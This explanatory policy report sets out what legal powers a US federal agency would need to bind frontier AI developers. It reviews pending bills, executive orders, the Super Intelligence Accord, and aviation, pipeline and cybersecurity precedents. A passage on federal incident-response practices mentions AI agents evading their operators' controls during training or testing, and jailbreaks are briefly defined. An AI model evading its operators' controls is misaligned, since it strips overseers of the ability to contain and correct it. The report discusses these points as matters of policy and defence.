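# Legal powers a federal body would need to direct frontier AI developers

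## How a federal agency gets the power to bind a private company

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of the bills now before Congress set the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training. Several federal bodies already study the technology, test models when a developer agrees, and advise the president. None has directive power over the whole industry, meaning legal power to require a company to act or stop, with a penalty if it refuses. Only Congress can grant that power, and as of early December 2026 it has not.

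The Constitution gives Congress the power to make law and barely mentions agencies, so an agency may do to a private party only what a statute allows. The Supreme Court said in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers the power. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how nearly all federal agencies work, likewise bars an agency from imposing a sanction, or issuing a substantive rule or order, outside the jurisdiction that Congress has delegated to it.

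A delegation is usually quite specific. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill on frontier AI, contains a typical one. It would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks (developers' written accounts of how they assess and limit severe risks from their models), following a prescribed procedure. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold that brings a developer under the law, but could not lower it. If a smaller training run later produced a dangerous model, the official would have to ask Congress to change the law. Courts also limit delegations that are too broad or too vague.

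### What a president can do without Congress

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch, whose officials must follow it if it is lawful. Private companies are not part of the executive branch. The leading case on how that limits the president's power over them involved the steel industry.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize and run most of the country's steel mills because steelworkers were about to strike. The companies sued. The government argued that the president's executive powers and command of the armed forces authorized the seizure in an emergency. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the order needed a basis in an act of Congress or in the Constitution, and that it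 had no basis in either.

Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. Truman's seizure fell in the weakest category because Congress had debated a seizure power in 1947 and left it out of the law, and he lost even though the country was at war. A president who used an order alone to forbid a company to train a model would be in the uncertain category at best.

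An executive order can, however, bind private companies when it draws on a statute that already gives the president or an agency the power to do so. Several such statutes cover exports and emergencies. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models. This was awkward because Congress wrote the law for a different purpose.

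The recent orders on AI mostly stay within these limits. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 directs agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government early access to their models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. An earlier order, from December 2025, targeted state AI laws. It directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge them in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has consistently argued that a president cannot eliminate state laws. Butler has a stake in the dispute, but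 the order is consistent with his argument, since it has the task force challenge state laws in court and does not declare any of them void.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SI Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. A developer that misses the deadline will not have broken a federal AI statute, because there is none to break, but it may annoy a president who has plenty of other ways to put pressure on it.

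### Rules, orders and guidance

An agency with delegated authority can take several forms of action, and their effects on a company differ greatly.

A rule is a requirement of general application, such as "every frontier developer must test for assistance with biological weapons before release", that binds everyone it covers much as a statute would. To make one, the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and then issues a final text with its reasons. This notice-and-comment procedure is in section 553 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, and the FRONTIER Act prescribes it for every regulation under the bill. It commonly takes a year or more.

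An order is a binding decision addressed to a named company on its own facts: this developer must stop offering this model until it repairs this fault. The company usually gets some kind of hearing and a route to court. (The Administrative Procedure Act's own definitions are a little wider than this. Under the Act a rule can apply to a single company, and the grant of a license counts as an order.)

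An agency can publish guidance, such as its reading of a statute or a statement of how it plans to use its discretion, without going through notice and comment because guidance does not bind anyone by itself. Companies still read it closely, since it shows how the agency is likely to treat them. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would displace a state law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even a final version would be only the agency's opinion on preemption, and a court would have to settle the question.

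### The five powers

The authority to direct a developer consists of five powers: to make rules, inspect, withhold approval, issue orders, and enforce. Congress can grant some and leave out others. An invented company, Quillon, will illustrate how leaving out each power limits an agency.

Quillon has just trained a model above the 10^26 threshold. Its testers find that the model gives a layperson real help growing a dangerous pathogen. A rival plans to release a similar model in three weeks, and Quillon's managers want to release theirs first. Suppose a federal agency has four of the five powers.

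If the agency cannot make rules, the only safety standard that applies to Quillon is the company's own framework. If the managers revise it so that the test result now counts as acceptable, inspectors will find the company in compliance. The agency could still order Quillon to fix the model, but it would have to argue from scratch about what "safe enough" means, and do so again with the next developer.

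If the agency instead can require testing but has no power to inspect, Quillon can file a two-page summary stating, truthfully, that it tested, and leave the alarming result in an internal memo. The agency has no right to demand the memo, question the testers or run the model itself, so it approves the release based on the summary. This gap is probably the hardest for outsiders to notice, because every other part of the system seems to be working.

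Without an approval requirement, Quillon has to follow the rules and allow inspections, but it can launch without permission. Suppose it releases the model on Tuesday, and the agency reads the test results on Thursday and orders a withdrawal. If the model runs only on Quillon's servers, the order works, but the model has already been available for two days. If Quillon has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, thousands of people have copies that no order to Quillon can recover. Approval also delays a developer more than the other powers do, and lawmakers sometimes leave it out on purpose. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, lists rulemaking, audits, emergency orders and penalties, but no requirement for permission before release.

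An agency that cannot issue orders has no quick way to make a company fix a model that is already in use. Suppose Quillon's model has been writing the company's own code for a month when inspectors discover that its security is poor. The agency can begin a new rule, which takes a year, go to court over past violations, or refuse to approve the next model, but the security problem remains in the meantime.

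Finally, the agency needs the power to enforce its decisions. Without it, Quillon could read the rule, admit the inspectors, hear that the agency has refused approval, receive an order to stop, and still release the model without penalty. A small penalty would be little better, because Quillon could treat a fine below what the model earns in a day as a business expense.

### Where federal law stands in December 2026

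No general federal statute on frontier AI is in force. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected AI bills in Congress, listed only one enacted law in August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. That act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. It shows that Congress can bind technology companies, though Congress has not done so on the safety of frontier models. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reported in late November that the federal government relies largely on voluntary safeguards, while states have moved ahead. California's frontier law took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

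The main federal proposals, with their status in early December, are these:

- The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would create a Commerce Department regulator with rulemaking and emergency powers. Its lead sponsors in the House are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction on July 23 and its referral to two House committees.
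- The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from Reps. Ted Lieu (D-Calif.) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).
- The American AI Security Act, from Reps. Josh Gottheimer (D-N.J.) and Mike Lawler (R-N.Y.), would require a National Security Agency review before release. Its sponsors introduced it on November 10, and it went to two House committees, MeriTalk reports.
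- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), from Sens. Josh Hawley (R-Mo.) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Conn.), would make release conditional on an Energy Department testing program. It dates from September 2025 and went to the Senate Commerce Committee.
- Anthropic's draft bill has no sponsor. Politico published it on October 16, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The company then said that it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported.
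- The National AI Charter Act, from Rep. Pramila Jayapal (D-Wash.), would make AI companies obtain a federal charter in order to operate. It is a framework from October 1 and not yet a bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) makes clear.
- The Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz draft, from two Republican senators and a Democrat, reworks a 2023 bill and would reportedly make companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* The senators were still negotiating in November, by the account of Kyler (2026), in *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort*.

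Reps. Sara Jacobs (D-Calif.), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Va.) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Sen. Adam Schiff (D-Calif.) announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 in a release carried by Targeted News Service.

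None of these proposals has passed either chamber. The lame-duck session, between the November election and the new Congress, has produced new texts but no votes on them. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and perhaps a December floor vote on a combined package (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has rewritten the bill instead, and Obernolte has not signed on to the new version. Lieu said on November 9 that the kill switch bill could pass before the session ended.

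A crowded calendar explains only part of this. On December 1 the House gave final passage, by 249 votes to 176, to a large overhaul of federal permitting that covers data centers among many other things, according to WBJB's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026). Lawmakers are also trying to attach limits on AI chip exports to the annual defense bill. But WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reports that there is still no clear consensus on which core ideas belong in a final law on frontier safety.

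### What changes in January

Any bill that has not become law when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, will expire. Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, the kill switch bill and the others will have to reintroduce them under new numbers and start over in committee. The drafts and frameworks are unaffected because nobody had introduced them.

Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The majority chooses the committee chairs and decides what reaches the floor. That helps Lieu, who joins the House leadership, and takes the Senate agenda away from John Thune, now the majority leader. Democratic control also shifts the bargaining over state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding certain obligations, while Trahan's revision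 keeps stronger state laws in place. The reporter Rebecca Kern suggested in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) that Democrats may now hold out for more safeguards and refuse concessions they would have accepted this year.

The Democratic majority is too small to legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join. President Trump, who has objected to anything that might hold the industry back, can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. That is 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, about 31 and 11 more than the Democrats have. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a forecast by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain for this reason. Republican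 co-sponsors therefore matter a lot, but the strongest bills have few. Of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare (SAFE, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act), only SAFE has one.

Even if Congress passed a bill quickly, it would take time to affect developers. If the president signed the original FRONTIER Act on March 1, 2027, the first rules would be due at the end of August, and developers would have until March 2028 to publish frameworks that meet them. If the SAFE draft were signed the same day, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other provisions would not take effect for 18 months, until September 2028.

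## Directing, coordinating and advising

A government body can try to change what a company does in three ways. It can direct the company, using a legal power to make it act or stop. It can coordinate, by getting several agencies, and sometimes companies, to work from one plan. Or it can advise, by studying a problem and recommending what someone else should do. Official announcements often don't distinguish between the three, and a task force that "oversees" an industry may have no legal power over any company in it.

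An agency has directive power if a developer that refuses its instructions breaks the law and the agency can then fine it, sue it or stop the activity. A body is policy-only if the government can respond to a refusal only by arguing, publishing a complaint or buying from another company. This test counts only lawful responses, so it excludes informal retaliation. An angry president can harm a company that refuses, but a court may block the retaliation, and the company cannot know in advance what it has to do to avoid it.

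Many federal bodies can compel some actions but not others, so their authority is best assessed one demand at a time. For example, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, can subpoena an airline's maintenance records but cannot make the airline repair a plane. It also helps to assess authority over other agencies separately, because some bodies can bind most of the civilian government but have almost no power over a private company.

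### What a developer can refuse today

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer may ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. Earlier drafts set the access period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

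Quillon, the invented company, has a new model that gives a layperson real help with growing a pathogen. The order might not cover this model, because the benchmark measures cyber capabilities. If it does, Quillon can offer 30 days of access, two days, or none, and still release the model on its planned date. Officials could not reinterpret the framework as a permit system, because section 3(c) of the order withholds any authority for one.

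Outsiders have little basis for judging the White House's voluntary AI testing framework. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). In a letter dated September 9, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

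The government's main civilian tester of frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

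In September Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the Center was renamed accordingly. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact for testing, working through voluntary agreements and standards. A developer can have good reason to sign an agreement, since government testers may know things about weapons or foreign hackers that the company does not. But the Center cannot require a company to sign or hold back a release because its testers found a problem.

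The Center is also small and unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. A new director lost the job within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The Center has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the Center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear political influence over the findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the Center more money and prominence.

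On September 29, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should monitor its models during training and use, and have both an internal team and an outside auditor check the monitoring. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems. Banks organize their risk controls in much the same way, but bank examiners can enforce those controls, whereas the Accord creates no regulatory requirements and Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that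 the government also appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method.

On December 3 officials met the signatories to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the December 31 deadline covers both the internal team and the outside auditor. The signatories committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same day. The AP reported that, as of early November, the administration had not yet explained how it would monitor the companies.

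Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 to coordinate the federal effort on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the group. Trump also named Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* observes that the administration is not presenting the group as a conventional regulator.

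The Force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. At the same meeting it commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That week its leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". But no general federal rule sets how quickly a developer must notify anyone or defines adequate corrective action, and the Force has no stated power over a company that falls short. Michael is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), but developers can decline to use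 it unless a statute requires them to.

Members of the Force do have powers in their own jobs. Ferguson's commission can sue companies for deceptive practices, and Michael's department buys AI. The Justice Department, which announced its own task force on November 5, also has existing powers. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the group will organize the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and recommend priorities. Prosecutors can compel a company that has broken a law, but coordinating them creates no new offenses, so they could act on Quillon's release only if it also involved fraud or another existing offense. When the government did compel a developer, by restricting foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June, it used a letter from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, as Schneider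 (2026) recounts in *Emergency Pod*.

Clayton has defended the administration's approach by comparing it with aviation, telling CNBC that the country "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time". Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports the remark and adds that Clayton thinks existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harms from AI. The comparison is worth pursuing because aviation has one federal body that advises on safety and another that compels compliance, both with long records.

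### Aviation: one body recommends, another compels

The NTSB dates from 1967. Congress made it fully independent in 1974, reasoning that a department should not investigate accidents its own decisions may have helped cause. The Board determines why a crash happened and recommends changes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Transportation Department, writes the rules and can ground a plane. When the Board sends the department a recommendation, the secretary of transportation has 90 days to answer in writing and must give reasons for rejecting any part of it. The secretary, airlines and manufacturers can all decline to adopt the Board's recommendations.

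The Board has issued more than 15,000 recommendations across all kinds of transport. By its own count, recipients have acted favorably on more than 80 percent of them. This is a very good record for a body that cannot compel safety changes, but the figure probably overstates the Board's influence somewhat, because investigators have some idea of what a recipient will accept and the Board can count an alternative fix as acceptable. The figure also leaves out how long each change took.

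The FAA sometimes took many years to act on the Board's recommendations. TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing 230 people, after vapor ignited in a nearly empty fuel tank. That December the Board recommended design changes to keep explosive vapor out of tanks. The FAA issued its final rule in July 2008, more than eleven years later, and gave airlines roughly nine more years to refit existing planes. In 2001, before the rule was issued, a fuel tank exploded on a parked Thai Airways jet in Bangkok and killed a flight attendant.

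The FAA can act much faster when it chooses to. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the FAA ordered airlines to ground about 171 planes of that type until inspectors had checked them, and airlines were legally required to comply even if they disagreed.

The two cases are not quite alike, because grounding planes for inspection is simpler than redesigning fuel systems, and the FAA had to weigh costs that the Board could leave to others. The FAA first judged the best solution, filling tanks with gas that cannot burn, to be too expensive. It changed its mind after its own engineers developed a cheaper system, so some of the eleven years went into engineering. But an agency with directive power may still fail to act in time. The FAA had that power throughout the eleven years and did not use it. In 2019 it grounded the 737 MAX only after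 a second crash, when the two crashes had killed 346 people and most other countries had already grounded the plane.

A recommendation can also work quickly. After an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan Washington National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, the Board reviewed flight records and counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when helicopters and commercial planes near the airport had come closer than they should. On March 11 it urged the FAA to close one helicopter route whenever planes were using certain runways. The FAA, which already had a temporary restriction in place, announced permanent ones three days later. The Board had no more legal power here than it had over fuel tanks, but its count was startling, the fix was easy to make, and the crash had drawn national attention.

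The Board also needed the FAA to act on its advice. If the Center found a serious fault in a frontier model today, it could tell the developer, but no federal regulator could turn the finding into a requirement for every developer. The Center also lacks the Board's independence and subpoena power, and it no longer publishes.

### Pipelines before and after the Colonial attack

Pipeline cybersecurity went from voluntary to mandatory within weeks, so it comes closer than aviation to a before-and-after comparison. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has been responsible for pipeline security since Congress created the agency in November 2001. For two decades it relied on voluntary guidelines and reviews.

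The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed this program in December 2018. TSA's guidelines asked operators to identify their own critical facilities and give them extra protection. Operators of at least 34 of the 100 most important pipeline systems had identified no critical facilities. TSA's pipeline branch had shrunk from 14 full-time positions in 2013 to one in 2014. An agency that cannot impose requirements has trouble justifying a large staff, and without staff it has little idea whether companies follow its advice.

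Colonial Pipeline carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the East Coast. In the year before the company was hacked in 2021, TSA asked it to take part in voluntary security reviews, and Colonial put them off. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, later told Congress that it had not refused, and blamed the delay on the pandemic and a move to new headquarters. Because the reviews were voluntary, the delay had no legal consequences. On May 7, 2021, criminals who had entered through an old remote-access account with no second login check locked Colonial's business computers. The company shut the pipeline for five days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. It is not known whether a review would have found the account.

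TSA issued its first mandatory directive 20 days after the attack. It required about 100 operators to report cybersecurity incidents within 12 hours, name a coordinator the government could reach at any time, and compare their practices with the old guidelines within 30 days. A second directive in July required specific protective measures. Operators that refused could now face civil penalties.

TSA could move this fast because a 2001 provision, section 114(l)(2) of title 49, already let its administrator issue a security directive immediately, without notice and comment, when transportation security requires it. Such a directive lapses after 90 days unless an oversight board of senior officials ratifies it. TSA therefore had the power to issue directives even while its program was voluntary. The June framework and the Accord aren't backed by any such power. After an equivalent attack involving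 a frontier model, officials would first have to find an existing statute that applied, or wait for Congress to pass one.

The first versions were flawed. TSA kept the July directive confidential for security reasons, and much of it prescribed measures such as password resets and software patches on fixed schedules. These measures suit office networks, but operators complained that they could disrupt or even endanger the machinery that runs a pipeline, where computers may have to stay on for months and a patch can break them. In 2022 TSA lengthened the reporting deadline from 12 hours to 24. In July 2022 it replaced the fixed measures with required outcomes, such as separating office networks from control systems, and let each operator propose how to achieve them, subject to TSA's approval. It did not propose permanent rules until November 2024.

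A regulator of frontier AI would probably go through something similar. An agency that has only run a voluntary program will not know the industry well enough to write good requirements in two months. TSA could correct its mistakes because its directives were easy to revise, but operators still had to follow the poor version for a year. These dates show how fast TSA acted, but not how many intrusions it prevented, which is much harder to measure.

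Federal advice on AI incidents is now voluntary, much as pipeline advice was before 2021. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in October 2026 for cases in which AI agents evade their operators' controls during training or testing. The practices cover much of what a rule would, including shutting down the unwanted behavior, confirming containment before the agents resume work, and notifying the government.

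### Power over agencies is not power over companies

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, has much more power over civilian federal agencies than over private companies. Under a 2014 law, the department can issue "binding operational directives" that civilian agencies must obey, though the directives don't cover military, intelligence and other national security systems. On the night of December 13, 2020, after investigators learned that Russian hackers had put malicious code in the network software SolarWinds Orion, CISA used a related emergency power to order agencies to disconnect the affected product by noon the next day. As many as 18,000 customers had installed the compromised update, most of them outside the federal government, and for the companies among them the same instruction was only advice. The White House later said the hackers had broken into nine federal agencies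 and about 100 companies.

CISA keeps a public catalog of software flaws that hackers are known to be using. Since November 2021, civilian agencies have had to fix each listed flaw by a deadline, usually within two or three weeks. By September 2023, CISA reported, they had fixed more than 12 million instances of these flaws. Many companies also use the catalog to decide what to patch, but the deadlines don't bind them.

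Congress has given CISA some power over companies through separate, narrow statutes. CISA ran a mandatory security program for high-risk chemical plants until July 2023, when Congress let the statute lapse and the agency lost its authority to inspect them. A 2022 law will require companies in critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents once CISA's final rule takes effect.

The June 2026 order on AI makes the same distinction. It has Homeland Security issue binding directives to speed up the cyber defense of civilian agencies, because the 2014 law allows that, but it offers developers a framework they may join. The clearinghouse it sets up for finding and fixing software flaws is also a voluntary collaboration with industry. That may be enough for this purpose, since companies generally want to fix flaws in their own software and mainly need a way to avoid duplicating work.

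Power over agencies can still affect a company to a limited extent. In September 2017 Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to find and remove software from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus firm. Kaspersky lost its federal users and a good deal of its reputation, but it could sell to other Americans until 2024, when the Commerce Department prohibited those sales under a different legal authority, over foreign technology in American supply chains.

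The National Cyber Director, a White House post that Congress created in 2021, has less power still. The director advises the president, reviews agencies' cybersecurity budgets and tries to get them to follow one strategy. An agency that disagrees may have to argue its case to the president. That gives agencies a reason to cooperate, but a much weaker one for independent commissions, whose members have traditionally been more insulated from the White House. A Homeland Security report in September 2023 counted 45 federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents, spread over 22 agencies. The director's office has tried to align cybersecurity rules, and in 2024 its officials asked Congress to help bring independent regulators into that effort. Stan reports that Sean Cairncross, the current director, will also join Clayton in running the Super Intelligence Force's working group on the Accord.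 That assignment does not let him order a signatory to hire an auditor.

Congress can also give a coordinating body leverage over regulators without letting it command them, as it did in 2010 with the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The Council brings together the heads of the main financial regulators and is chaired by the Treasury secretary. Under section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act, it can recommend stricter standards for a risky financial activity to the agency that regulates it. The agency must then impose those standards, or similar ones that the Council accepts, or explain in writing within 90 days why it will not. The Council reports the outcome to Congress.

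Money market funds were a test case. Savers treat them much like bank accounts, and a run on them had deepened the crisis of 2008. In August 2012 Mary Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), dropped a reform because three of the five commissioners would not support it. The Council published draft recommendations in November. The SEC then returned to the subject, proposed rules in June 2013 and adopted them in July 2014 by three votes to two, so the Council never had to issue a final recommendation.

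The pressure seems to have helped, although new commissioners and further staff research also changed the outcome. The new rules still took nearly two years. They let some funds block withdrawals when their cash ran low, which in March 2020 probably gave nervous investors a reason to withdraw before they could be blocked. The SEC removed that feature in 2023. A duty to adopt or explain can stop a regulator from ignoring a problem, but it doesn't ensure that the solution is good. It also works only if the regulator receiving the recommendation has binding powers. If the Super Intelligence Force had the Council's section 120 power today, it could send a recommendation on frontier models to the FTC or the Commerce Department, and the recipient could truthfully reply that it has no general authority to impose it.

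### Getting results without directive power

Policy-only bodies still change what companies do, mostly through publicity, procurement and the threat of regulation.

Publicity works when outsiders can see the problem and the fix is affordable. The NTSB has both advantages more often than most agencies, because crashes make news and its reports are public. Witnesses may also have somewhat less reason to hold back from the NTSB than from a regulator, because its job is to find causes and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. This is a good argument for keeping some bodies policy-only, since investigators who cannot punish may learn more and are free to criticize the regulator.

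Federal work on AI gives up much of this advantage. The benchmark under the June order is classified, the White House has not published the framework, and the Center has stopped reporting how models perform. There are good reasons for some of the secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model helps with cyberattacks could help attackers. But when an agency advises a developer privately and publishes nothing, the developer can reject the advice without public consequences. According to the AP, members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

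Publicity can also fail for decades when the fix is expensive. After a 1969 crash in Connecticut, the NTSB began urging railroads to install systems that automatically stop a train before a collision, but most railroads did not. In September 2008, a commuter train in Los Angeles ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress made the systems mandatory within weeks. Railroads finished installing them in December 2020, five years after the original deadline, which Congress had extended in 2015.

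Procurement gives the government the leverage of a large customer. In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A contract can require testing, tight security or access for inspectors, and a company that signs must comply or face the contract's remedies. With eight suppliers, the department can credibly threaten to drop one. But a company can refuse to sign, and the terms normally cover only what the government buys, so Quillon could supply the Pentagon with a restricted version of its model and sell the dangerous version to everyone else.

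The threat of regulation influences companies only if they believe it. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to put its measures into law, so a developer might comply now hoping to avoid stricter rules or to shape any later law. For most of 2026 that threat was weak, because Congress was passing nothing and Trump was telling reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The Democratic majorities arriving in January make it somewhat stronger, though the president can still veto a bill.

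Earlier voluntary commitments give some idea of what to expect from the Accord. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made commitments on AI safety to the Biden White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored them on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. A company that kept its commitments without disclosing it could still score low, but the differences between commitments are still informative. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Good security for weights is expensive, and the public can rarely see whether a company has it.

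## How a developer's own rules differ from public authority

The promises to the White House that Jennifer Wang and her colleagues scored were short. Frontier developers also write much longer rules for themselves, in safety frameworks, corporate charters and contracts with outside evaluators. Some of these go further than any American law. Developers' own rules differ from a regulator's in five ways: who writes them, who can change them, who can see whether the company complies, who can act on a breach, and whether competitors must follow them too.

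### Who writes the rules and who can change them

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023 and that eleven other companies had adopted similar ones by March 2026. A framework usually names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company plans to have ready when a model reaches them. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, one such capability is significantly helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For models that can do this, Anthropic promises a set of protections it calls ASL-3, which include automated filters, controls on which users can be exempted from them, and security against theft of the model's weights.

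OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follow much the same design. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal advisory group recommends whether the safeguards are good enough, management decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

A developer can rewrite its own framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the directors. The company promises to publish the new version by the day it takes effect. By contrast, a federal agency that wants to weaken a rule normally has to go through public notice and comment, and its reasons have to hold up in court if the change is challenged.

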